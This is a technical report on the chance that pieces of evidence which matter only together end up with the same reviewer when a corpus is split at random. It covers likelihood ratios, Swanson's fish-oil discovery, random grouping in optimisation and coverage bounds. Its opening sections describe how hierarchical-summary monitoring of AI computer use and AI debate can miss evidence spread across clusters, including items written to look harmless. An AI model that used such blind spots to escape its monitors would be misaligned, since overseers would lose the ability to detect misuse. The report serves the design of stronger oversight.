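# Random, Repeated and Overlapping Groupings of Evidence: How Likely Are Items That Matter Only Together to Be Read Together?

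## What is jointly decisive evidence, and why does dividing a corpus lose it?

Layered review is a way to examine a body of material, or corpus, that is too large for one reader. Someone splits the corpus into groups, a separate reader judges each group, and another reader works only from those judgments. The readers may be people, language models, or debates in which two AI systems argue before a judge. Some conclusions rest on two or more pieces of evidence that each look harmless alone. If the split sends those pieces to different readers, no reader can draw the conclusion, however skilled they are.

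In this report, an *item* is one unit of evidence, such as a document, a transcript or a log entry. A *cluster* is the set of items that one *reviewer*, human or machine, sees together and judges. The items in a cluster need not resemble each other, although elsewhere the word usually implies that they do.

### What passes from one level to the next

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs a system of this kind on requests in which Claude operates a computer (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*). A model first compresses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), into a few hundred. Hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, then fit into a single prompt, and a model writes a report on the overall pattern with pointers to interactions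 that a human can check. Anthropic uses the system because a classifier that processes one request at a time can't distinguish a click on a website button that is part of a software test from one that is part of a click farm defrauding advertisers.

Evidence of a click farm survives the first layer of summaries because every summary records the clicking. Less repetitive evidence may be lost. Anthropic's staff rated 98% of a sample of summaries sufficiently complete, but they compared each summary with its own interaction. Their rating therefore doesn't measure whether summaries keep details that matter only in combination with details from other interactions.

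In debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for a person to check, two debaters similarly break a hard question into subquestions until one is narrow enough for a human to judge. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), a debate about a large change to a program ends with the judge checking only which version of a software library runs in production. For such splitting to be safe, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) requires a simple rule, a "one-step aggregator", that returns the right answer to the original problem whenever it receives the right answers to the sub-problems.

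Now let the sub-problems be "does this cluster contain evidence of wrongdoing?", and let two clusters each hold one half of a telling pair. The right answer for each cluster is no. The rule therefore receives two correct noes, exactly what it would receive from two clusters with nothing in them, and no rule can separate the two situations. Every reviewer was right and the answer at the top is wrong. (This is an objection to splitting evidence by cluster and asking that question. Debaters who know about the pair could choose a different split.)

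A top-level reader with a wider view can use only the evidence that reaches it. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system in which models debate possible limitations of scientific papers, with each debate confined to one category of criticism. The separate moderators cannot reason across categories, so a final panel step considers every surviving claim from all five sceptical perspectives at once. By then, the lower debates have filtered out most of the claims that deserved rejection on their own, and these could easily include a claim that looks weak alone but strong beside another.

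Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, put this loss into an equation. They measure the fidelity ρ of a divided system as the fraction of the ideal score that it keeps, and factor it:

ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(aggregator) × ρ(model)

The first factor is what would remain if the workers who read the chunks wrote the best reports the format allows and the manager merged those reports ideally. The middle factor covers the manager's mistakes, and the last covers the workers' mistakes. Jointly decisive evidence is lost in the first factor, so Xu and colleagues conclude that where this factor dominates, a divided system stays below the best attainable performance however good the models are.

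The experiments used texts of up to 128,000 tokens and models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. On five of six tasks, splitting the text worked about as well as reading it whole, or better, partly because a model's accuracy falls as its input grows. On the sixth, the models had to name a masked character in a long dialogue script, and scores stayed low unless the manager received nearly the entire script. Clues about a character are spread throughout a script, and few of them mean much by themselves. This explanation still applies, although the models are now old.

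An example from the same work shows when a split can still succeed. To find the second-smallest number in a long list, a planner can ask each worker for the *two* smallest numbers in its chunk, which always suffices. If each worker returns only its second-smallest number, the manager may never receive the right one. The better method depends on knowing beforehand what sort of thing could matter to the manager, and usually nobody knows this about a pair of documents that mean nothing separately.

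### A definition by likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence E compares two hypotheses, H1 and H0, by asking how much more probable E is under one than under the other:

LR(E) = P(E given H1) / P(E given H0)

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds between the hypotheses unchanged, and a ratio of 100 multiplies the odds on H1 by 100.

For example, a store-room's log might contain two entries for the same night. Entry A records that the camera failed, and entry B records that somebody opened the door out of hours. Under H0 the two events are unrelated. Each happens on 1 night in 100, so both happen on 1 night in 10,000. Under H1 somebody switches the camera off in order to use the door. Each event still happens on 1 night in 100, but always on the same nights, so both happen on 1 night in 100.

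A reviewer who sees only A calculates 0.01 / 0.01 = 1 and has learned nothing. So has a reviewer who sees only B. A reviewer who sees both calculates 0.01 / 0.0001 = 100. The arithmetic behind the jump is the ordinary rule for combining evidence:

LR(A and B) = LR(A) × LR(B given A) = 1 × (1 / 0.01) = 100

Given that the camera has failed, an open door is certain under H1 but has only a 1-in-100 chance under H0, which gives a likelihood ratio of 100. Only someone who has both entries can calculate that ratio. A manager who receives a separate report on each entry, each correctly stating a ratio of 1, can multiply the two but will get 1 instead of 100.

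Whether a ratio of 100 settles the question depends on the starting odds. The pair raises the probability of H1 to about 84% if it was 1 in 20 beforehand, but only to about 9% if it was 1 in 1,000. So the definition needs a threshold τ, the ratio at which a reviewer would treat the question as settled. A set of k items is **jointly decisive** when its ratio reaches τ, no smaller part of it reaches τ alone, and no way of dividing it into parts gives ratios whose product reaches τ. (Evidence against H1 works the same way with the hypotheses exchanged.) If two items out of a set of three already settle the question, the relevant set is the pair and k is 2.

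The condition about multiplying excludes ordinary corroboration, in which each item counts by itself and the items add up. The table compares three situations. In all of them, H0 is the same as in the store-room example, and under H1 the pair turns up in 1 case in 100.

| Situation | Frequency of each item under H1 | Ratio of each item alone | Product of the two ratios | Ratio of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
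| Joint evidence, no individual signal | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Joint evidence, weak individual signals | 2 in 100 | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| Ordinary corroboration | 10 in 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

The fourth column shows the best estimate a manager can make from two accurate reports that give only a ratio. For corroboration, this estimate equals the true value, so dividing the corpus loses nothing. With weak individual signals, the manager gets 4 when the true value is 100. This is a serious loss, but a ratio of 2 is at least a reason to set the item aside for another look. With no individual signal, A looks the same as every uninformative item in its cluster, so even a conscientious reviewer has no reason to mention it.

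Multiplying the ratios can also overstate the evidence. Two reports that go back to one witness may each have a ratio of 10. Multiplying gives 100, but the pair still has a ratio of 10 because the second report adds nothing to the first.

### Synergy and linked premises

In information theory, synergy is the part of the evidence that only a combination carries. The standard example, which *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) sets out, uses two independent fair coins and a target that is 1 exactly when the coins differ. Either coin alone carries zero bits of information about the target, but the two together carry one bit, which determines the target completely. Partial information decomposition, a framework that *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) credits to Williams and Beer in 2010, separates synergy from information that the sources share and from information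 that only one of them has.

Real items may contain several of these at once. *Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain* (2025) gives an example with two sources, each containing two random bits. The target consists of the first bit of each source and a third bit that depends on whether the two remaining bits differ. Two reviewers with one source each would correctly report one bit apiece, but neither could report the third, so a cluster that produces one finding may still have missed another.

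The likelihood ratio is a better tool than synergy for this question because it measures the strength of what was actually observed. Synergy is an average over everything that might happen, so it can make decisive evidence look negligible. In the store-room example, with both hypotheses equally likely at the start, the two log entries carry only about 0.015 bits on average, all of it synergistic. The average is this low because on more than 98 nights in 100, neither event occurs. On the rare night when both occur, the likelihood ratio is 100.

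Argumentation theory, the study of how reasons support claims, has a related distinction that *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* traces to Stephen Thomas in 1977. Convergent premises each support a conclusion separately, while linked premises support it only together. *Linked Argumentation* gives the example of rain and a temperature below 0°C, which together imply black ice on the road. The example shows why theorists have had trouble drawing this distinction. Rain alone suggests black ice to somebody who knows that it usually freezes at this time of year. Whether an item counts as harmless therefore depends on what the reviewer already knows.

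*Against Making The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2006) doubts that there is a real difference between linked and convergent arguments. In *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, Yu and Zenker (2022) examine tests of whether each premise is relevant on its own and of how the argument's strength changes without one of them, and conclude that the problem of telling the two structures apart is unsolved. Yu (2025), in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, abandons both kinds of test and sorts arguments by type instead. The likelihood-ratio definition avoids much of this difficulty because it makes the hypotheses and background knowledge explicit, but it requires probabilities that a reviewer of real documents seldom has.

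### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The best-known real case comes from Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, and concerns Raynaud's syndrome. *Raynaud's Phenomenon* (2024) describes the syndrome as episodes in which the blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow excessively in response to cold or stress. Doctors call it primary when they find no underlying cause and secondary when it accompanies another illness. Among autoimmune diseases, that illness is most often systemic sclerosis.

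*EpiphaNet*, a paper about discovery software, reconstructs Swanson's steps. Searching the articles on Raynaud's, he found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and red cells that deformed less easily than normal. He then searched the literature on those properties of blood for titles that did not mention Raynaud's. Some of these articles reported that dietary fish oil lowers the viscosity of blood and makes red cells more deformable. Put side by side, the two sets of reports suggest that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients. (Accounts of his method differ: *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* denies that he started from one disease and searched outwards for an unknown partner.)

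Swanson published the medical argument in 1986. *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles on what fish oil does to the blood with 34 articles on how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's. No citations or other bibliographic clues marked the connection, and by his account nobody had proposed the treatment before. Small and Garfield, of the Institute for Scientific Information, qualified this in a letter, arguing that indirect citation paths of several steps may join such literatures but that finding them takes sophisticated computer analysis. Such paths would have been little help to a person reading through either set of articles in the 1980s.

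Ordinary specialisation had separated these articles, with the same effect as dividing them for review. A reader of an article on fish oil and blood viscosity would have no reason to think of Raynaud's without knowing that the patients' blood is viscous, and nothing in the Raynaud's articles pointed to fish oil. Finding the link required at least one article from each side, so k was 2. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* records the phrase Swanson coined for such cases, "undiscovered public knowledge", and lists other links he found the same way, including one between magnesium and migraine.

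*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a double-blind trial at Albany Medical College that bears on whether the inference was true. Researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, then cooled the patients' hands and timed the onset of an attack. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's who had an attack in the first test, 5 of 11 on fish oil no longer had one at the six- or twelve-week visit, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. Patients with secondary Raynaud's did not benefit. Swanson cited an early report of the trial as support for his thesis in a letter, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge* (1989).

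Later reviewers were less enthusiastic. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009), a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of treatments for Raynaud's, included three trials of essential fatty acids. It found no significant differences for the nutritional supplements, and reported that most of the 20 trials were negative, of poor quality and from before 1990. The joint reading gave researchers a hypothesis worth testing, but the trials have not settled it. The two sets of articles were therefore never jointly *decisive* by the strict definition, but they are still one of the best examples of how careful readers can hold the halves of an inference for years without anyone drawing it.

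### Notation and a running example

A *partition* of a corpus of N items places every item in exactly one cluster. If each cluster holds m items, there are c = N/m clusters. A *round* is one complete partition and a review of every cluster in it, and R is the number of rounds. The jointly decisive set has k items.

The rest of this report uses one example, in which N = 625 items are divided into c = 25 clusters of m = 25. In a round, 25 reviewers each read one cluster and pass one finding to a top reader, who therefore also has 25 things to read. Suppose the camera entry is item 112, in cluster 5, and the door entry is item 480, in cluster 20. The reviewer of cluster 5 sees a faulty camera among 24 other unremarkable entries, and the reviewer of cluster 20 sees only the entry about the door. Neither reviewer reports the entry, so none of the 25 findings that reach the top reader mentions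 either event.

If both entries had fallen into the same cluster, one reviewer could have compared them. *Co-location* is the event that all k items of a jointly decisive set lie in one cluster. A reviewer who sees only one cluster, with no notes from other clusters and no memory of earlier rounds, needs co-location to settle the question, because by definition no smaller part of the set is enough. Seeing part of the set may not help at all. For example, if the question is whether three fair coins show an odd or even number of heads, seeing one or two of the coins gives no information about the answer.

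Co-location isn't sufficient, because a reviewer can read all k items and fail to connect them. Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's suggests how easily this happens. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* tested software that listed every topic sharing intermediate links with Raynaud's. Fish oil was on the list, so both halves of the inference were available to the program, but fish oil ranked 1,025th by number of shared links.

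## How likely are k items to share a cluster after one random split?

In the store-room example, the camera entry went to cluster 5 and the door entry to cluster 20. If someone shuffles the 625 items and deals them again into 25 clusters of 25, the chance that these two entries share a cluster is 1 in 26. For three items that matter only together, the chance that all three share a cluster is about 1 in 704.

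In a random split, once some items have their places, each remaining item is equally likely to get any place that is left. *Introduction to probability* (2018) uses "random" in the same sense in an exercise that divides 16 students into four groups of four. The probabilities depend only on the shuffle and the cluster sizes, so they apply to every set of k items, whatever the items contain. This includes items written to look harmless, as long as their author can't predict the shuffle.

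### Placing the items one at a time

Put the camera entry in first. It can go anywhere. Its cluster then has 24 free places, and the whole corpus has 624. The door entry is equally likely to take any of the 624, so it joins the camera entry with probability 24/624, which is exactly 1/26. A third item would find 23 free places in that cluster out of 623, a fourth would find 22 out of 622, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the probability p that all k items share a cluster:

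p = [(m − 1)(m − 2) … (m − k + 1)] / [(N − 1)(N − 2) … (N − k + 1)]

Counting pairs gives the same answer. Each cluster of 25 contains 300 pairs, so the 25 clusters contain 7,500 of the corpus's 195,000 pairs, or 1/26.

Each of the k − 1 fractions in the formula is a little below m/N, which equals 1/c, so p is close to (1/c)^(k−1). The exponent is k − 1 rather than k because the first item can land in any cluster, and only the others have to join it. The chance that all k items land in a particular cluster chosen beforehand, such as cluster 5, is about (1/c)^k. The items could share any of the c clusters, so multiplying that chance by c also gives (1/c)^(k−1).

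The table gives the exact values for the running example, the approximation, and the exact values when the clusters are twice as large. Since 625 is not a multiple of 50, the last column is for 12 clusters of 50 and one of 25.

| Items in the set (k) | Clusters of 25, exact | Approximation (1/25)^(k−1) | Clusters of 50, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 26 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 13 |
| 3 | 1 in 704 | 1 in 625 | 1 in 171 |
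| 4 | 1 in 19,900 | 1 in 15,625 | 1 in 2,270 |
| 5 | 1 in 589,000 | 1 in 390,625 | 1 in 30,700 |

Each additional item makes it 27 to 30 times less likely that all the items share a cluster. The approximation is good for pairs but overstates the chance by 13% for three items, 27% for four and 51% for five, because each item placed in a cluster leaves fewer places there for the others. The error is small when m is much larger than k².

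Doubling the cluster size multiplies p by roughly 2^(k−1). The chance doubles for a pair, rises about fourfold for three items, and rises almost ninefold for four. Reviewers still read each of the 625 items once per round, so the total reading doesn't change. But there are now only 13 reviewers, and most of them have 50 items to compare instead of 25, which may make them less likely to notice the connection.

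### Independent assignment and unequal clusters

A simpler way to split a corpus is to assign each item a random cluster number from 1 to 25, without checking how full the clusters are. The door and camera entries then share a cluster with probability exactly 1/25, and (1/c)^(k−1) becomes exact. This probability is slightly higher than the 1 in 26 from balanced clusters, only because the clusters vary in size. With 625 items, the largest cluster typically has about 35 items and the smallest about 16.

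For a pair, the effect of unequal sizes has a short formula. Let m be the average cluster size and s² the variance of the sizes, that is, the average squared distance from m. If the items are placed at random into clusters of those sizes, then

p = (m − 1 + s²/m) / (N − 1)

Equal clusters have s² = 0, which gives p = 24/624 as before. Independent assignment produces an average s² of 24, which raises the numerator to 24.96 and gives p = 24.96/624, or 1/25. Any inequality in size raises p, because a cluster's number of pairs grows roughly with the square of its size. If ten items move from one cluster to another of equal size, the second therefore gains more pairs than the first loses.

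This improvement concentrates the work and most of the benefit in the largest cluster. With 24 clusters of 20 items and one of 145, the chance for a pair rises to 1 in 13, the same as with clusters of 50, and the chance for three items rises to 1 in 77. But about 70% of the pairs that share a cluster, and 95% of the triples, are in the cluster of 145. That cluster's reviewer has nearly six times the normal load, and almost all of the benefit depends on that reviewer making the connection. For a pair, the chance of meeting in one of the other 24 clusters falls to 1 in 43. In the limit, all 625 items are in one cluster and p is 1, but the items are no longer divided.

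The same caution applies to clusters that follow existing boundaries, such as one cluster per employee or per month. These often differ greatly in size, and an average p for the whole corpus can look respectable when most of it comes from one or two enormous clusters. (Such a split isn't random either, so p is then only the proportion of all possible sets that it keeps together. A particular set is either together or apart.)

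### When only some of the items meet

Suppose the store-room question needs a third entry, which records that the guard was called away. All three entries share a cluster in only 1 round in 704, but two of them share one much more often.

The easiest way to find the chance is to work out how often all three stay apart. After the first entry takes its place, 600 of the remaining 624 places are in other clusters. If the second entry takes one of those, 575 of the remaining 623 places are in clusters that hold neither. The three entries are therefore all apart with probability

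(600/624) × (575/623) = 0.887

and at least two of them meet in the other 11.3% of rounds. Almost all of that figure is rounds in which exactly two meet (11.1%), since all three meet in only 0.14%.

The gap widens quickly for larger sets. With four items, at least two share a cluster in 21.5% of rounds, at least three in 0.55%, and all four in 0.005%. With seven, at least two share a cluster in 59% of rounds, but all seven do so in only about 1 round in 595 million. The same arithmetic applies in the birthday problem, where a small group of people probably includes two with the same birthday but is very unlikely to have one birthday in common.

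The value of a partial meeting depends on the evidence. A reviewer who has both the camera failure and the guard's absence may find the coincidence odd enough to set the entries aside for a later round. But in the earlier three-coin example, a reviewer with two coins is no better off than one with a single coin. The 11.3% is therefore an upper limit on how often a single round can give a reviewer a useful combination of the three items. The chance of settling the question in that round is at most 1 in 704.

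### Several decisive sets in one corpus

A large corpus may contain many jointly decisive sets. If there are S of them, each with k items, a random round brings together S × p sets on average. With 26 decisive pairs, for example, an average of one pair per round will share a cluster. The formula holds even if the sets overlap, because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent.

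When no two sets share an item, whether one set lands in a single cluster is very nearly independent of whether another does. The chance that at least one of the 26 pairs lands in a single cluster is therefore about 1 − (25/26)^26, or 64%. When sets do share items, multiplying the probabilities this way can give a badly wrong answer.

If items A and B share a cluster, and A and C do too, then B and C must as well. All three pairs therefore meet in 1 round in 704, whereas treating the pairs as independent would give (1/26)³, or 1 in 17,576. Under independent assignment, any two of these pairs are exactly independent of each other, but the three together are not.

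A more realistic case is a corpus in which many decisive sets depend on the same central documents. The expected number of triples that meet in a round is 0.142 both for 100 separate triples and for 100 triples that all contain A and B and differ only in the third item. With separate triples, at least one meets in about 13% of rounds. With the shared items, no triple can meet unless A and B do, which has a 1 in 26 chance, so at least one triple meets in only about 3.8% of rounds. When A and B do meet, nearly four of the triples come together on average. Two corpora with the same expected number can therefore differ by a factor of more than three in how likely a round is to bring at least one triple together.

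### Random grouping in large-scale optimisation

Researchers in large-scale optimisation have used this calculation since at least 2008. They try to find the values of typically about a thousand variables that minimise some function of all of them. Evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter a population of candidate solutions and keep the better ones, deteriorate rapidly as the number of variables grows. Cooperative coevolution divides the variables into groups and improves one group at a time, holding the other variables at their current values.

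The method works poorly when variables interact, meaning that the best value of one depends on the value of another. If the function improves only when two variables change together, and they are in different groups, neither change helps on its own and the algorithm discards both. The variables correspond to the items in this report, and the groups to clusters.

Yang, Tang and Yao (2008), in *Large scale evolutionary optimization using cooperative coevolution*, proposed dividing the variables at random and drawing new groups at the start of every cycle. In this report's notation, with c groups and R cycles, their theorem gives the chance that two interacting variables share a group in at least j cycles:

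P(at least j) = Σ (from r = j to R) C(R, r) × (1/c)^r × (1 − 1/c)^(R−r)

Here C(R, r) is the number of ways to choose r cycles from R. For 1,000 variables split into 10 groups of 100 over 50 cycles, Yang and colleagues calculate a 0.9948 chance that the pair meets at least once and a 0.9662 chance that it meets at least twice. They assume in their proof that each variable is placed independently, which gives the pair a 1/10 chance of meeting in each cycle. Because the algorithm makes groups of equal size, the exact chance is 99/999, which lowers the first result only to 0.9946.

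These figures are for a pair, groups of 100 and 50 cycles, so they aren't directly comparable with the much lower 1 in 26. *Cooperative Co-evolution for Large Scale Optimization Through More frequent Random Grouping* (Omidvar, Li and colleagues, 2010) extends the theorem to v interacting variables. With c groups, the chance that all v land in one particular group is 1/c^v, so the chance that they share any group is 1/c^(v−1) per cycle. With 10 groups and 50 cycles, the chance that the variables meet at least once drops from 0.9948 for two variables to 0.0488 for four. (The text beside this result mentions ten variables, but the calculation uses four.) For five variables, the chance is close to zero after 50 cycles and roughly 60% after 10,000.

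Omidvar and colleagues concluded that the groups should change much more often. The original algorithm used 5 million function evaluations to run 50 cycles, but the same number could have run about 3,800. They tested the idea on seven standard functions, and two of the versions they compared differ only in how often they regroup. With 1,000 variables, the version that regrouped more often had a better average on six functions but a much worse one on the seventh, Rastrigin's function (245 against 7.7, where lower is better).

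These experiments are only partial evidence that bringing interacting variables together is what helps. One of the largest improvements was on Ackley's function, where the average error fell from 1.76 to practically zero. But *Cooperative coevolutionary Modified Differential Evolution with Distance-based Selection for Large-Scale Optimization Problems* (Zhong and Munetomo, 2022) lists Ackley's function as separable, which means that its variables can be optimised one by one. Frequent regrouping must therefore have some other benefit too.

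The 2008 experiments are also hard to interpret. On two nonseparable functions with 1,000 variables, the full algorithm of Yang and colleagues beat a version that optimised each variable alone, with averages of 0.10 against 79 and 987 against 1,480 (lower is better). But the full algorithm also adjusted a weight for each whole group. Without that step, random grouping scored 83 and 2,630, worse than optimising single variables on both functions. Omidvar and colleagues later found that the weighting step usually made no useful contribution on their own seven functions, so the two sets of results conflict on what produced the gains. The probability formula holds in either case because it follows from the random split.

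Zhong and Munetomo use a procedure that produces unequal groups. It takes 1,000 variables in random order and gives each one an equal chance of joining any existing group or starting a new one. In 100,000 trial runs, the most common number of groups was 45, and group sizes ranged from 1 to 76. They estimate a pair's chance of sharing a group as 1 in 45 per round, as if there were 45 equal groups. This is too low, because groups that start early have longer to grow. Calculating the chance step by step gives about 1 in 34. Ten equal groups would raise the chance much further, to 1 in 10, but each would contain 100 variables, and they wanted small groups because they are easier to optimise.

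Random grouping is still in use. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training*, split all the parameters of a language model into four equal random groups and redraw the groups at every training step. With so few groups, two given parameters are in the same group in a quarter of the steps, and four given parameters are all in the same group in 1 step in 64. For the same computing time, the method achieved 92% of the accuracy gain of a standard training method that uses more memory, compared with 67% for a version that altered all the parameters at once. Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to clearer feedback, since each trial changes only one group, so the result is not evidence about how often interacting parameters need to share a group.

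Other work tries to avoid relying on chance. Omidvar, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperative Co-Evolution With Differential Grouping for Large Scale Optimization*, introduced a way to build the groups automatically from the problem itself. Methods of this type measure the effect of changing one variable, measure it again with a second variable altered, and treat the two as interacting if the effect differs. Zhong and Munetomo found that random noise in the function's values makes this test fail, so much so that differential grouping put every variable into a single group. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WCC*, instead trained a controller to decide when to divide the variables, and it left them undivided more often as the interactions became denser.

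Differential grouping has no fast equivalent for documents. An optimiser can change any two variables and evaluate its function instantly, but testing two log entries requires somebody to read them side by side. Testing every pair in the running example would take 195,000 such readings.

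## How many reshuffles give a stated level of assurance?

In one round, only 7,500 of the corpus's 195,000 pairs share a cluster, but the reviewers can shuffle all 625 items and read them again. Each shuffle gives the camera and door entries another 1 in 26 chance of sharing a cluster. After 77 rounds, there is a 95% probability that they have done so at least once. It takes about 387 rounds to reach the same probability that every pair in the corpus has shared a cluster at least once.

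### The number of rounds for one given set

In one round, a set of k items fails to share a cluster with probability 1 − p. If the shuffles are independent, it fails in all R rounds with probability (1 − p)^R. Its chance of coverage, meaning that it shares a cluster at least once, is therefore

P(covered after R rounds) = 1 − (1 − p)^R

To find the number of rounds, choose a tolerable chance of failure δ, set (1 − p)^R equal to it and take logarithms:

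R = ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − p)

For a pair, −ln(1 − 1/26) is 0.0392. An assurance of 95% means δ = 0.05, and ln(1/0.05) is 2.996. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 76.4, so the reviewers need 77 rounds.

| Assurance for one given set | Pair | Triple | Four items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 rounds | 488 | about 13,800 |
| 90% | 59 | 1,621 | about 45,800 |
| 95% | 77 | 2,109 | about 59,600 |
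| 99% | 118 | 3,241 | about 91,700 |

When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so 95% assurance takes roughly 3/p rounds. For a pair, that is 77 rounds, and only another 59 rounds cut the chance of failure by a factor of ten. Larger sets of items need many more rounds. After 77 rounds, a triple has had only a 10% chance of sharing a cluster, so "95% coverage" means little without a value of k.

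The average wait for a given set is 1/p rounds, which is 26 for a pair. The chance that the pair has met after 26 rounds is only 64%, and for rarer sets the chance after 1/p rounds is about 63%, so higher assurance takes more rounds than the average wait. The same wait appears in *Uniform Universal Sets, Splitters, and Bisectors* (Burjons and Rossmanith, 2025), where each attempt at a search discards a random half of a large collection and looks through the rest. All k wanted items survive with probability about 1 in 2^k, so the search needs about 2^k attempts on average.

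### Three guarantees that sound alike

A claim of "95% coverage" could be any of three guarantees.

| Guarantee | Meaning | Rounds for pairs | Rounds for triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given-set | Any one set, fixed before the shuffles, has a 95% chance of coverage | 77 | 2,109 |
| Average | The expected share of all sets covered is 95% | 77 | 2,109 |
| Every-set | There is a 95% chance that no set at all remains uncovered | 387 | 14,436 |

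The given-set and average guarantees need the same number of rounds because random shuffling gives all sets of the same size the same chance of coverage. If each of 195,000 pairs has a 95% chance of coverage, the expected number covered is 95% of 195,000. The actual share hardly varies from one series of shuffles to another. After 77 rounds, about 9,500 pairs have never shared a cluster, give or take about 200.

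A plan that isn't random can meet one guarantee without meeting the other. A fixed list of clusters that covers 95% of the pairs satisfies the average guarantee, but the remaining pairs have no chance of being read together. The high average doesn't help somebody worried about one particular kind of connection if that connection is among the missing 5%.

The every-set guarantee follows from the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Let M be the number of possible sets of k items. Each remains uncovered after R rounds with probability (1 − p)^R, so

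P(at least one set uncovered) ≤ M × (1 − p)^R

Making the right-hand side equal to δ gives

R = ln(M/δ) / −ln(1 − p)

For pairs, M is 195,000 and R is 387. For triples, M is about 40.5 million and R is about 14,400. If the expected number of uncovered sets is at most 0.01, the chance that every set is covered is at least 99%. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) uses the same step to prove that random clusters can cover everything.

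The bound is nearly exact in this example, even though adding the probabilities counts some failures more than once. After 387 rounds, the bound on the chance of a missed pair is 4.99%, and subtracting the largest possible double count lowers it only to 4.87%.

The every-set guarantee is stronger than necessary for most purposes. If the decisive pair was in the corpus before anyone drew the shuffles, the given-set guarantee applies to it, even though nobody knows which pair it is. If several sets may be decisive, M can be the number of decisive sets instead of the number of all possible sets. For 26 decisive pairs, 160 rounds give a 95% chance of covering every one, and this holds even if the pairs share items, by the union bound. M has to include all 195,000 pairs only when someone could choose the pair after learning the schedule, or when an overseer wants assurance about the whole corpus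 without guessing how many decisive pairs it has.

The guarantees also respond differently to a larger corpus, and *Partial Covering Arrays* (Sarkar, Colbourn and colleagues, 2016) shows the same contrast in software testing. A covering array is a list of tests in which every group of t program settings goes through all its combinations of values. The number of tests needed grows with the logarithm of the number of settings. But if each setting has v values and a fraction ε of the groups may miss some combinations, v^t × ln(v^t/ε) tests are enough for any number of settings. For groups of three on/off settings and ε = 5%, that is about 41 tests, whether the program has 20 settings or 20,000.

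Likewise, if the corpus grew a hundredfold to 62,500 items and still went into 25 clusters, 95% assurance for a given pair would take 74 rounds, slightly fewer than now. Assurance for every pair would rise from 387 rounds to 598. (No reviewer could read clusters of 2,500 items, so this only illustrates the formula.)

### Why the last few pairs cost so much

Each round covers, on average, 1 in 26 of the pairs still uncovered. That is thousands of pairs at first and less than one pair per round near the end.

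| Rounds | Expected pairs still uncovered | Share of pairs covered | Chance that no pair is uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 70,334 | 64% | practically 0 |
| 77 | 9,516 | 95% | practically 0 |
| 154 | 464 | 99.8% | practically 0 |
| 231 | 23 | 99.99% | practically 0 |
| 311 | 1 | over 99.999% | 37% |
| 387 | 0.05 | over 99.999% | 95% |

The last remaining pair takes another 26 rounds on average to bring together. The last ten pairs take about 75 rounds, almost as many as the first 185,000 pairs. In each of those rounds the reviewers still read all 625 items, and nearly every pair they see has already shared a cluster. By round 387 the average pair has done so about 15 times.

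This is the coupon collector's problem of how many cards someone must buy, one at a time and at random, to own all n kinds. Erdős and Rényi (1961), in *On a Classical Problem of Probability Theory*, describe it as throwing balls at random into n urns until none is empty. When j urns are still empty, the next ball lands in one of them with probability j/n, so filling another takes n/j balls on average, and filling the last takes n. Adding the stages gives an average total of n × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), or roughly n × (ln n + 0.58). Erdős and Rényi also found that, for large n, the chance of finishing within n × (ln n + x) balls approaches exp(−e^(−x)).

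In clustered review, the coupons are the pairs, and each round delivers a packet of 7,500 different ones. Berend and Sher (2025), in *On a Conjecture of Schilling Regarding the Coupon Collector's Problem*, give upper and lower bounds on the average number of packets needed to collect every coupon. For 195,000 coupons in packets of 7,500, the bounds differ by barely one packet, and the average is about 326. This is an approximation for reshuffled partitions, because the paper's packets can contain any 7,500 coupons, whereas the pairs in a round must come from 25 clusters. The estimate agrees with the table, where the chance of complete coverage passes one half at about 320 rounds.

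### The threshold for random coverings

*Random covering designs* (Godbole and Janson, 1996) gives the closest exact theory. It analyses how many clusters of m items must be drawn, one at a time at random from all possible clusters of that size, to cover every set of k items. Each cluster contains C(m, k) of the C(N, k) possible sets, where C(a, b) counts combinations as before, so any plan, random or not, requires at least C(N, k)/C(m, k) clusters. In the running example, the minimum for pairs is 195,000/300 = 650 clusters, or 26 rounds.

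Godbole and Janson proved that if the number of random clusters is

[C(N, k) / C(m, k)] × [ln C(N, k) + x]

then the chance of covering everything approaches exp(−e^(−x)) as N grows, with k and m fixed. This is the limit that Erdős and Rényi found for coupons. The proof shows that near this number of clusters the count of uncovered sets closely follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for a count of rare and nearly independent events. If the expected count is λ, the chance that it is zero is then close to e^(−λ).

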